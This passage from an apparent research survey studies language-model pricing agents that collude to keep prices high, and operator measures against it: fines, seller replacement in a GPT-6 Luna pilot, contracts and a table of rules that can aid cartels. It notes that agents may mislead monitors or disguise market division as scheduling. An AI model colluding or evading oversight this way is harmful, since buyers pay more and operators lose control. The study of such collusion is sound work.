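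The program also fined firms for much the same patterns that determine the tier, and its notices advised them to diversify. The results are therefore good evidence that agents respond to monitoring with penalties, but weak evidence that the penalties helped buyers. Average prices and consumer surplus would show whether buyers benefited. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would show how much of the agents' response was due to the fines.

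### Replacing a seller

An operator might also try to end collusion by removing one of the sellers. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried this in a small pilot of five markets that ran for 30 rounds. The pilot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with the two-seller price market and P1 prompt of Fish and colleagues. Cahyono counted a market as collusive from the second round in which both prices lay between about 1.70 and 2.32, a range that includes the monopoly price.

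Collusion formed in three of the five markets, and prices stayed above the monopoly level in the other two. Cahyono then continued each market for ten rounds in three versions. Across the three collusive markets, both prices stayed in the range in all 30 rounds when both sellers remained, in 9 of 30 when a new agent replaced one of them, and in 1 of 30 when new agents replaced both.

Replacing sellers ended collusion by raising prices, so buyers were probably worse off. The new sellers opened near the highest price they believed buyers would accept, which was above the monopoly price.

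Each version of the pilot had only 30 rounds, ten in each of three markets. Ten rounds are too few to show whether collusion would have returned, since the original pairs took 13, 21 and 23 rounds to start colluding. Cahyono concluded that the pilot gave no usable test, because new agents did not start from competitive prices. A better test would use a model that competes when it has no history, or add a new seller programmed to always charge the Nash price.

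### The same rule can serve buyers or sellers

Stable partners, a shared history and enforceable promises help agents that share a charging station cooperate, but they can also help sellers keep prices high. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can be harmful if the agents ignore everyone else's interests, and give collusion as an example.

A contract can turn sellers A and B in the first section's price table into a cartel. Suppose it requires anyone who charges the low price to pay the other seller 6. If B charges high, A now earns 8 by charging high and 4 by charging low. If B charges low, A earns 6 by charging high and 5 by charging low. Both therefore keep their prices high, even in a single round.

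| Rule | What the operator has to provide | How it could help sellers collude or harm buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Lasting identities, visible past actions and no known last round | Sellers can punish price cuts |
| Reputation | A reliable record that follows each agent to new partners | Future competitors learn who has undercut |
| Mediator | A trusted party that sees who delegates and keeps to its published plan | One pricing service sets high prices for all sellers |
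| Contracts | Proof of each agent's actions and the power to collect payments | Sellers fine one another for price cuts |
| Monitoring and penalties | A competitive benchmark, reliable detection and the power to fine | Fines may target harmless specialisation and miss high prices |
| Replacement | The power to remove sellers or erase their memory | New sellers may start with even higher prices |

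A competitive benchmark is probably the hardest item to provide, because the operator must estimate costs and demand, and the sellers have a reason to mislead it. Contracts are easier to supervise, since the operator can read them before enforcing them. The operator could accept agreements about who charges a vehicle at what hour, and reject payments that depend on a seller's price. But an agreement about which firm makes which product may look like harmless scheduling, even though the firms in Lin and colleagues' study could use it to divide their market.
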